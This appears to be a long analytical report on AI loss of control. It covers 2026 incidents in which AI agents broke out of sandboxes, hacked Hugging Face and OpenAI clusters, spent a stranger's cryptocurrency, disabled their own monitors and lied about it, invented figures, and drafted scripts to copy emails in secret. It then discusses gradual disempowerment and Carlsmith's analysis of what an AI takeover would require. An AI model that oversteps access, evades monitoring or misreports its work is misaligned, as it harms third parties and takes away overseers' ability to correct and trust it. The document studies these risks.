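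The rest of Russell's account goes further than the report. The agents that took over the cluster were not the ones that attacked Hugging Face. They ran on a different unreleased model in a separate test, though they used keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind. The report gives no figure for how much of OpenAI's computing power was affected. According to the report, customer data and products were not affected. OpenAI also kept its own access, and its staff stopped the test runs that evening. It would be fair to say that the agents had administrator control of a research cluster for part of a day, but this description relies on OpenAI's own account because the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the company's infrastructure.

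### Cases that came to light months later

After July, OpenAI reviewed its records and found more cases. In one, on 18 June, an agent looking up public spending on medicines got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health scheme, and opened public and private files. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The authorities said the agent had not reached anyone's personal data.

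In October OpenAI published four more cases from June, two of which it classed as critical. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, one agent needed to buy something for its task, found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and paid with it. It considered whether it had permission, then reasoned that the owner had probably abandoned the money and that someone else might steal it anyway. Another agent, told to look for public information, got into an organisation's internal system and changed it. It downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data, did not tell its evaluators about this, and kept its access after its changes were reversed. A third kept trying after a government website blocked it, until it could download 24 years of data on hospital beds. The fourth reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated, and kept improving its method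 after the task was finished.

Some of the same behaviors appear in six cases OpenAI disclosed on 16 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes a model that searched for exposed access keys and, when it still couldn't find the earnings figures it needed, invented them. OpenAI had known about this case since 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. With the September disclosures, the company gave itself six working days to publish simple cases and twelve to publish those that need a minor investigation.

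SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an old German wiki for software developers, which had seen some 20 edits in ten years. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not made the episode public. Late in September it also disclosed that agents had tried to get around protective measures on public websites. The sites its agents had misused included those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the Census Bureau and the Department of Education, although the government data was public. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* adds that in at least 53 cases an agent had sent an outside service an image from a ChatGPT user's activity, which it had no right to share.

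According to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, OpenAI has notified more than a hundred organisations and expects its ongoing search of about 50 petabytes of records to take months, so the count is still incomplete.

### Cases that monitors caught sooner

On 20 September, an agent in training got past its network restrictions and consulted a public chatbot while trying to identify the author of a blog post. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Mediafax reports that OpenAI then found similar cases that its monitoring had rated as less serious than they were. In some of them, the agent had failed to get the information it was looking for, and reviewers mistakenly concluded that it had not reached anything outside the restricted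 network.

In two October cases, agents doing ordinary programming work inside OpenAI weakened monitoring. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent took an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching the workplace chat as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor so that its program would match another one, then told the user that it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI hasn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring. The second agent's false denial is harder to explain as eagerness to follow instructions.

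The latest case dates from 17 October, and OpenAI disclosed it on 18 November. An agent in training was writing a document about health and fitness. Partway through, it replaced its working history with a summary to save space, a routine step known as compaction. Cornelißen (2026), in *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie*, explains that the summary was accurate, yet the agent began looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. It then wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing emails to an outside address, but never ran them. Automatic monitoring caught the case. OpenAI suspects the behavior was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but says it is uncertain. The case doesn't fit instrumental convergence well, since copying the emails would not have helped the agent write the document.

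### Other developers and ordinary users

Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September, which Hindustan Times summarises. All came from security tests that Anthropic had mistakenly connected to the internet. One model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems installed. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and then backed off. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the test setup gave it no working way to do so, and it then read a user's personal information.

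The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs and ended them within an hour of detection. Hindustan Times reports 19 actions in total, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They included attempts to manipulate people. The rate of 8% of runs applies only to those tests, but it is one of the few figures here that also count runs where nothing went wrong.

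In February 2026, a case occurred outside the laboratory when Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, asked an agent built with the OpenClaw software to suggest which emails she could delete and to wait for her approval. The agent had handled a small practice inbox well for weeks. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces an agent's earlier context with a summary, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent deleted and archived hundreds of emails while she told it from her phone to stop. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that she had to run to her computer and kill the processes there.

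### How the cases compare

The table sets out the main cases. A dash marks a value missing from the accounts named above.

| Case (2026) | What the agents exceeded | Time to detection | Time to stop | Harm | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox, February | Instruction to wait for approval | Immediate | Until she reached her computer | Mass deletion and archiving of emails | User killed the processes |
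| Medicare portal, 18 June | Access rights | 54 days | Over before detection | Access to private files, no personal data | — |
| Cryptocurrency wallet, 26 June | Use of someone else's money | Over two months | Over before detection | One unauthorised payment | — |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Sandbox and another company's security | Under 3 days (Hugging Face), 9 days (OpenAI) | Under 3 days | Theft of credentials, code and data | Many runs ended for unknown reasons; Hugging Face blocked the rest |
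| OpenAI's research cluster, 19 July | Sandbox and administrator rights | Same day | 5½ hours from alert to first stop | Exposure of secrets, rebuilding of the cluster | OpenAI stopped the tests |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Rules of the test | — | Within an hour of detection | — | — |
| Anthropic's four cases | Intended boundary of the test | — | — | Loss of records, exposure of personal data, malicious software on real systems | One agent backed off; otherwise — |
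| Outside chatbot, 20 September | Network restrictions | 15 minutes | About 2½ hours | None known | OpenAI stopped the run |
| Monitoring switched off, 3 and 6 October | Oversight of the agents | — | — | Gaps in monitoring | — |
| Email scripts, 17 October | Assigned task | — | — | None | Agent never ran the scripts |

Every one of these cases is a deviation, the lowest degree on Apollo Research's scale. This is a judgement, because no account includes the cost of the damage, but replacing credentials and rebuilding servers should cost far less than the threshold for the next degree. The Hugging Face attack and a single payment from a stranger's wallet are therefore rated the same.

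None of the cases meets the 2026 definition of loss of control either, because people regained control without extreme cost. Russell uses the phrase more broadly, calling them "significant loss of control events". According to Hindustan Times, a United Nations scientific panel adopted a similar definition in September, under which loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Yue's agent met that definition for a few minutes, and OpenAI's agents met it for several days in July.

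### Whether any of the agents could have survived a shutdown

Nothing in the reports suggests that the agents could have kept running without OpenAI's computers. In July they ran commands on other companies' machines, but the models were still running on OpenAI's computers, so the agents stopped when the test runs ended. OpenAI lists stolen credentials, code and data, but does not report that agents copied any model's weights.

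OpenAI needed more than a week to find every running version of the research model, even without any known resistance. By 23 July it had shut down all known work with the model's family and locked away the weights, and on 25 July it stopped related training. On 29 July it found one more version still running and shut that down too.

Partial measures were less effective. OpenAI put its rebuilt server into service on 6 July, and within two days agents had found a new way out. Some ran on a model trained while the earlier message board existed, so wiping the server had not removed what the model had learned. On 19 July, different agents gained administrator rights using keys that the first agents had left behind. Switching off a program does not necessarily revoke the access it gained or remove the accounts it created.

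These cases provide little evidence about whether agents resist being stopped, because hardly any agent received a clear order to stop. Yue's agent received one and carried on. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, the agents that Wijk and colleagues quote responded mildly. Two decided to wait, and one told the others that this line of attack no longer worked. But the most active coordinators had already stopped running, so nobody knows how they would have reacted.

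Nearly all the other agents were in tests or training, often with safeguards off. OpenAI reports that its models can be more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they run with the instructions and software it uses in its products. That is a reason not to apply the July figures to customers' agents, but it gives less reason to dismiss the risk inside AI companies, where the October agents switched off monitoring during normal work.

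### A warning, or a failure by the companies

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. The events of July offer some support for her view. Without human direction, agents divided up the work, found previously unknown software flaws, and went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

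Others emphasize what the company did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. On this reading, OpenAI's decisions are enough to explain the breach. It gave persistent agents impossible tasks, let them share a server and a password, saw them gain administrator rights, and restarted the tests two days later. A Hugging Face employee who worked on Hugging Face's own analysis told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

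OpenAI's training, and not only its security, appears to have contributed to the behaviour. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested in September that successful cheating had probably earned rewards in training, Financiarul reports. In one example from OpenAI's technical report, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software broke into where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward. Such probing became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI is responsible for how it trained the model, but other developers also train models by rewarding results, and a grader that checks only the result will reward any cheating that succeeds.

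The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times. More agents in use and more people looking for incidents would both raise that number even if each agent behaved as before, so the count can't settle whether agents are behaving worse. OpenAI's own list is also skewed towards the periods and behaviours the company has searched for.

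The cases since August are better evidence of whether weak security was the whole problem. If it was, better controls should have made incidents shorter and less harmful, and the incidents disclosed so far have been both. OpenAI flagged the September agent within minutes, and the October agents are not known to have damaged anything outside the company. But those controls depend on monitoring, and in October agents removed some of it while doing routine work. OpenAI also found several other agents that had launched software with monitoring switched off. Because agents can alter the tools used to watch them, companies have to keep checking them, rather than making a single fix as they could with a badly configured server.

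## How control could be lost gradually, and why it would be hard to take back

In all the cases of 2025 and 2026, an agent did something that its developer or user had not wanted. People could also lose control even if every AI system did its job and stayed within its limits. Companies, governments and ordinary users would hand tasks to AI one after another because it did them better or more cheaply, until they could no longer manage without it or change its course. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this passive loss of control could happen.

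### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though far from always. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or refusing to buy. The other is that these systems depend on people. A company needs workers and customers, an army needs soldiers, and an idea spreads only if people repeat it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because it has always existed.

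AI could remove the need for most human labour. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines could not do. If AI matched people at nearly all mental work, they would have little other work to move to. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of the economy and consumer spending about 70%. If wages shrink, people will have less to spend and so less influence over what the economy produces.

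The same reasoning applies to culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited how harmful it could become. That limit weakens if AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes much of the argument but accepts this point. Finally, states need taxpayers, officials and police, and even a dictator has to staff the security services with people who could refuse an order.

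Humans could lose control gradually without anyone planning it. A company that requires human approval for every decision is slower than one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its administration may fall behind its rivals. If people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, and the shortage makes AI more necessary.

In principle, each institution could correct the others. The state could protect people's incomes, for example. But AI companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and persuasion. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins with culture, because culture shapes the values by which people govern. In its account, a distorted culture leads to bad politics, then weak regulation, then faster adoption of AI. The passage making this argument presents the effects of social media as proof that this has already begun, but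 its only citation for those effects dates from 2014.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous while their influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

### From taxing wages to taxing AI companies

A hypothetical government raises $100 billion a year in taxes, $80 billion of it from wages and what wage earners buy, and the rest from companies. A strike that halted half of all paid work for a month would cost the treasury about $3.3 billion. It would also stop factories, trains and hospitals, so ministers would have to negotiate.

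Companies then replace most of their workers with AI. Strikes now disrupt much less, so the first leverage citizens lose is the threat to stop working.

As wages fall, the government taxes AI companies instead, until they provide $80 billion and wage earners $20 billion. The same strike now costs the treasury about $0.8 billion. Citizens have lost most of their leverage as taxpayers, and the government has less reason to pay for the schools that made them productive. If five AI companies pay the $80 billion in equal shares, one that threatens to move abroad puts $16 billion a year at risk, so ministers will probably listen to it first.

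To prevent poverty, the government pays everyone an income out of the new revenue. People's economic welfare now depends on how the state treats them, a change that Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Citizens can still boycott a product, but their spending power comes from an income that the government can cut.

Later the government automates its offices, police and army, replacing the officials and soldiers who might have refused an unlawful order. Better surveillance also lets the authorities break up a protest before it grows into a revolt, which leaves citizens without a last resort.

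People in this scenario can still vote, but they learn about the candidates from news that AI systems write, and the winners rely on AI to draft the laws. Taking AI out of the economy would cut the revenue that pays everyone's income, so many voters would have a good reason to reject a party that promised to do it. A free election could therefore keep the arrangement in place.

The nearest real comparison is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and needs little from its citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples, and urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after people. Its claim that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty does not fit Saudi Arabia, where oil pays for extensive public services. Saudis do lack an elected national government,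 which is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes wages. The comparison supports the claim that a government can ignore people whose money it doesn't need, but it is weaker evidence that an established democracy would start to do so.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the conclusion but doubts that taxes matter much. He puts more weight on rulers' need for people to do the work and on people's ability to rebel. If he is right, better tax rules would do little, and it would be more important to monitor the automation of work and policing.

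### Whether obedient AI would be enough

Mowshowitz stresses that humans could gradually lose control without any AI system being misaligned, disobeying, revolting or conspiring. Suppose two grocery wholesalers each have an AI purchasing agent that follows every instruction. One owner approves each order personally. The other lets the agent decide, restocks faster and wins customers, so the first owner stops approving orders too. If either owner alone went back to approving orders, that owner would lose business.

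Davidson thinks such pressures would concentrate power in a few hands, and he finds it hard to see how everyone could lose it. A few governments and companies lead in AI. If their systems are aligned, the people in charge can ask the AI where the competition is heading and get truthful answers, and they would have strong reason to stop before they lost everything. He accepts that all of humanity could lose power even with alignment solved, but guesses, in notes he calls very rough, that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Most citizens would lose their say whether a few people kept power or no one did. The difference matters more for recovery, because a small group that still had control could give some of it back, though it might not want to.

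In the comments on Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that it matters whom the systems obey. A government's AI might serve the government as an institution, while ministers merely approve what it produces. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say over it. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after trying to overrule Parliament, and James II was deposed. On that reading, the history of the monarchy resembles a violent AI takeover more than a gradual one.

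Kulveit and Davidson also mean different things by "aligned". Kulveit thinks his argument holds if AI does what its developer wants and approves. He accepts that it would fail if alignment meant doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. But even under the first, weaker meaning, Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI, so clearer definitions would not fully resolve their disagreement.

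A personal AI representative for everyone could help, and Kulveit and colleagues list such delegates among their proposals. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* illustrates why loyal representatives would not be enough, using the example of monkeys that live in a valuable forest beside a city, where humans make all the important decisions. Some of the monkeys have loyal human advocates, but other people and organisations in the city pursue their own growth, so the advocates would also need enough power in the city to save the forest.

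### What conversations with assistants reveal

Davidson's strongest argument for the opposing side is that people might not want truthful advisers. Customers would prefer AI that flatters them, companies would sell it, and nobody would hear the warnings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer some evidence on this. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and looked for exchanges that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on their values.

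Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Some users spent 50 to 100 or more exchanges asking for word-for-word romantic messages and instructions on when to send them, and apparently sent what they received. A few later regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me". In most cases the researchers could measure only the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person did afterwards.

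Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more approval than average. This supports one step in the argument, that a company training its assistant on approval could unintentionally make the problem worse. Such conversations also became more common in user-submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why, and the increase may partly reflect a change in who sent feedback.

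The study provides little evidence about institutions, because chat logs cannot show whether a tax office could still work without AI. It is also not independent support for the theory, since two of its four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself reported in early 2025 that labour's share of the US economy had stayed close to 60% for over a century, so the broad displacement it predicts had not yet appeared in that figure. In the discussion of Davidson's post, another of the paper's authors maintained that the process had begun and pointed to the AI arms race. But the race is evidence of competitive pressure, which is a cause of lost influence in the theory, and does not show that influence has been lost.

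### Whether owners, voters and courts would keep their influence

Davidson expects people to live on income from capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition from new copies could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax what remained. Aligned AI could also invest money for people who don't understand the new economy.

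Kulveit replied that property depends on a state that enforces it. Today a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but in an automated economy she could not. Owners can also invest in the wrong assets. England's landed aristocrats were rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Another participant pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. The answer was that AI systems would face the same restrictions, so the gains would go to the few people with access. Ownership may well keep some people in power, but it is a poor safeguard for people who own little.

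Davidson suggests giving everyone a sum from AI taxes, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. In the imaginary country, citizens would no longer depend on a yearly payment that ministers could cut, but they would still depend on the state not to change the rule or take the assets. The income also would not by itself give them a say in decisions. Mowshowitz expects owners to let their AI systems act without consulting them, because owners who insist on being consulted will earn less.

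In a comment on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), David Manheim objects that disempowerment implies losing some control people have now, and that writers define this control poorly. Even a large majority in a democracy can't simply order a company to switch off a data centre, since laws protect the company too. But a majority can change those laws over several years, and people would lose this slower power, according to the argument for gradual disempowerment.

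Lawmakers could require human oversight of important decisions or forbid AI systems to own assets. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by avoiding it. Mowshowitz adds that a supervisor who cannot follow a decision, and who risks dismissal for delaying it, will approve it. An AI system could also pay a person to pose as the owner of its assets. These are good reasons to doubt rules that require a person to approve every decision, but weaker reasons to doubt a law that lets a public body remove AI from a whole function.

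### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without real opposition. He argues that every feedback loop in their account makes matters worse, although new technologies have usually provoked movements both for and against them. How people interpret AI matters as much as what it does. Just as a rumour of failure can ruin a sound bank, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause conflict, change policy or reverse adoption before such AI exists.

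The process is unlikely to run smoothly. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and resist. They answer that companies would use their wealth to shape policy and opinion, and that automated security forces could contain protest. Resistance has also drawn much of its strength from strikes and from soldiers who refused to shoot, and automation weakens both. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early stages, when employers and governments still need people.

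There is a similar dispute about culture. Davidson says that people will remain culture's customers and will not pay for ideas that harm them. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what customers want. A third participant suggested that groups on humanity's side might still hold people's attention even if they produced only 1% of all content, because people can take in only so much, and past a certain quality more money adds little appeal.

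### Why recovery would be different

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to restore it. People could become dependent on AI without reaching that point. Gradual disempowerment would therefore be a catastrophe if people could never take back control, but otherwise a long bad period.

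When control is lost gradually, no single system is responsible, so recovery can't start with finding a rogue AI and its copies. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Switching off one purchasing agent would not change the market that made it necessary, and switching off many systems at once could stop payments, deliveries and hospital care. Circuit breakers, which interrupt fast failures among interacting systems, would not help because no sudden event would trigger them.

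Obedient systems have the advantage that they don't resist being replaced, and could even help plan it. Davidson argues that most of the work on a slow problem can wait, because there will be time to understand it and to use better AI against it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual loss of control may damage people's means of correcting it. Waiting is safe only if people can still act once the evidence convinces them. Davidson's argument might justify postponing research into remedies, but trained staff and alternative systems are much easier to keep than to rebuild.

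Competition is a further obstacle, since whoever withdraws first is at a disadvantage. Suppose two countries agree to take AI out of some function, and each gets a benefit of 8 a year while both comply. A country that secretly breaks the agreement gets 10 a year until the other notices, and then both get 5. If the other country notices after one year, the cheating country gets 2 more than by complying in the first year and 3 less in every later year. Let δ be the weight a government gives to next year's benefits compared with this year's. Complying is at least as good as cheating if 2 ≤ 3δ/(1 − δ), which means δ must be at least 0.4. If cheating goes unnoticed for three years, the minimum rises to about 0.74. If cheating gives a country a permanent lead, so that it keeps getting 10, no value of δ below 1 is enough.

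Davidson expects cooperation because only a few players have to agree and they meet repeatedly. But he also says it could fail if countries refuse to let others inspect their AI, because then nobody could verify compliance. One of the paper's authors added that even willing partners may disagree about how to divide the gains.

### What taking control back would require

The most basic requirement for taking back control is people who can still do the work. Suppose a benefits office handles a million claims a month and a caseworker can process 200, so running it without AI takes 5,000 people. If the office has kept 250 caseworkers, and each can train four newcomers every six months who then train others, it has 6,250 within a year. If it has kept only ten, reaching that number takes two years. If it has kept none, it must first find someone who knows how to do the work. AI could teach the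 newcomers, but someone has to be able to tell whether it teaches them correctly.

Sharma and colleagues do not count every lost skill as disempowering. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with satellite navigation. But the loss matters for regaining control, because people need the old skill as soon as they want to do without the new system.

The caseworkers also need readable records, software that runs without the AI, and a way to pay claimants. An untested fallback may fail when the office needs it. The office could test its fallback by processing a share of real claims without the AI every month, which would also keep its staff in practice. These tests cost money that a competitor might save, so companies are unlikely to run them unless the law requires every company to do so.

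Somebody must also have the right to withdraw the AI. A minister who wants to return the benefits office to human control may find that a private supplier owns the software and that the contract runs for another ten years. A law could require every such contract to allow withdrawal and the handover of records. The law would also have to name who decides and fund the transition, because the government in the imaginary country would lose tax revenue just as it began hiring people to replace the AI. For functions exposed to foreign competition, the government would also need an agreement with other countries, and each side would have to be able to check that the others were complying.

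A government could withdraw AI in stages, starting with functions where foreign competition is weak and human judgement matters most, such as courts, elections and the supervision of the police. Citizens would also need those functions to decide what to do about AI in other areas, such as warehouses.

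## Whether lost control would lead to catastrophe

Losing control of advanced AI would not necessarily cause mass death or permanently take decisions out of human hands. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the path to permanent disempowerment into six premises and estimated a probability for each. He was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk.

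### Carlsmith's argument

The argument is about AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, scientific research or persuasion. All six premises cover the years up to 2070, and each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

The first column of figures in the table is Carlsmith's. The others show how the result changes if alignment is harder than he thought, if people are better at stopping misaligned systems, or both.

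| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Alignment harder | Stopping easier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
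| Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **10.3%** | **1.3%** | **2.6%** |

The product is proportional to the probability of each premise. The two premises at 40% could raise it most, since certainty about either would multiply it by 2.5. Certainty that disempowerment would be a catastrophe would add only about 0.3 percentage points. When Carlsmith used low and high estimates for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises in his note on the change.

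The last premise is a judgement about value. Carlsmith gives a 5% chance that AI systems would create a good future after taking over. He accepts that sharing power with them may eventually be right, but wants people to choose it rather than have it forced on them. Here, catastrophe includes any lasting loss of humanity's say over its future, so the last premise is true by definition and the product of the probabilities is 5.4%.

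Companies are now spending heavily to build agents that plan. A reader who considers the first two premises settled would multiply the probabilities of the other four and get 9.9%. But the 40% used for the alignment premise is probably too low. When Carlsmith chose that figure, he noted that researchers might have 50 years to make progress, and they would have much less time if such systems arrived this decade.

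### Whether many stages make the answer too low

Multiplying several probabilities that each look high can give a small product. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, and ten give 11%. If people hesitate to call anything nearly certain, adding premises lowers the result whatever the evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple stage fallacy.

Carlsmith acknowledges the danger and adds two others. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI had already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions, they should be much more worried about the next step than they are today. The conclusion could also be true if a premise were false, for instance if a developer released a dangerous system by accident. For this reason he treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

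He replies that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. Some outcomes require several steps, just as a team has to win every round to win a knockout tournament. He also reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check because, as he admits, he was already used to thinking about the longer version.

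Nate Soares, a critic of Carlsmith's estimate, provides better evidence because he used the same three premises. Soares is an AI safety researcher who thinks catastrophe likely. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. The number of stages cannot explain the gap between this and Carlsmith's 5%, since both calculations have three. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 1.3 on whether the systems will be possible by 2070, and by 2.7 on how hard alignment will be. They differ most, by a factor of almost 5, on whether misaligned systems, once in use, would disempower humanity.

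### What a takeover would require

Carlsmith describes what an AI system would need to get from seeking power to holding it, and stresses that each step has obstacles. That power could be spread across several systems. He points out that chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run, even though no one person or institution rules it.

An out-of-control system would need copies on computers that its developer could not switch off. To run them, it would need its weights, suitable hardware and a way to pay for that hardware. If a server that can run one copy rents for $20 an hour, a thousand copies would cost about $175 million a year. A system might steal or earn that much, but the payments would leave traces with banks and hosting companies. No agent of 2026 is known to have come close to this.

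Hacking could provide some of the money and hardware. The evidence from 2026 is strongest on this point, since OpenAI's agents took over several of Hugging Face's server clusters in hours. In *Godfather of AI*, Egan quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying that an attacker has to succeed only once, whereas a defender has to succeed every time. That is true of breaking in, but to keep control, a system would also have to stay in, and every server it holds is another place where someone might notice it. Carlsmith adds that a system's hacking ability has to be judged against the defences of its time, which AI may also improve.

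A system could pay, deceive or blackmail people into giving it access that it cannot get by hacking. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* recounts that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent invented identities to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the AI developers' filters against cyberattacks. One refusal is little comfort, because a system could approach thousands of people and would need only a few to help, though each person who refused could report it.

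The hardest part of a takeover to explain is how a system would gain physical power. It could take control of automated factories, vehicles or weapons, where those exist, or hire people. Soares expects something more drastic, and thinks a sufficiently intelligent system could design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's blood and then kill everyone at once. The system could hire people over the internet to do the laboratory work. Living cells already build complex molecular machinery, so he thinks the main thing missing is the knowledge of how to design such machines.

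Carlsmith replies that without such technology, it is harder to describe how a system could take over, especially if its hacking ability is also limited. He notes that new technology often needs laboratories, experiments and time. Early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took years of improvement before one crossed the Atlantic. Soares answers that a nearly finished design for such machines would give a system much less power than a finished one, so the danger could appear suddenly. Cells are evidence that molecular machinery is possible, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone could design a new kind that works without repeated testing. This evidence is too weak to support a 95% probability of disempowerment.

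Meeting all these requirements would take time. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and is difficult to hide, so a system would have to avoid suspicion for years or quickly become too strong to stop once people noticed it. OpenAI took months to discover some of its agents' actions in 2026, which suggests that small intrusions can stay hidden for a long time, but not that a large industrial project could.

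Failed attempts may also warn people early. In 2021 Carlsmith listed behaviour that should worry people, including lying, escaping from test environments, gaining unauthorised access and manipulating rewards. Agents have since done all of this. He also explained why such warnings might not be enough. Developers may remove the visible behaviour and leave its cause. For example, penalising lies could teach a system to tell only lies that nobody will detect. More capable systems may also be better at predicting which attempts would fail, and so give fewer warnings. Even if everyone understands the danger, some companies or governments may continue for profit or advantage.

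Governments have restrained technology before, though. Nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer power stations, and human cloning has remained off limits despite interest in it. Carlsmith therefore considers it plausible that people would contain a series of increasingly serious failures. If AI improved very quickly, they would have less time to learn from each failure.

These requirements offer less protection against mass death than against disempowerment. A system could help to start a pandemic without holding territory, keeping its own servers running afterwards, or governing the survivors, though it would still need to be able to cause great destruction.

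### Whether AI's dependence on people would protect them

Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and chips come from factories that employ thousands of specialists. An AI system that killed these people or drove them away would soon stop working. Because the system depends on this infrastructure, people trying to regain control could target it.

A system that plans far ahead could avoid the problem by waiting. Carlsmith suggests that a misaligned system might behave well for a long time after its release because an open attempt to gain power would not yet be worth the risk. Meanwhile, companies might automate more of the work it depends on. The system could also provide services in return for money and influence, or get people to work for it through payment, promises or threats.

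Waiting has risks for the system too. Developers replace models quickly, and the next model might have different goals. Other misaligned systems might act first. To benefit from waiting, a system would have to stay in use, keep a secret copy running, or count on its successors to have the same goals.

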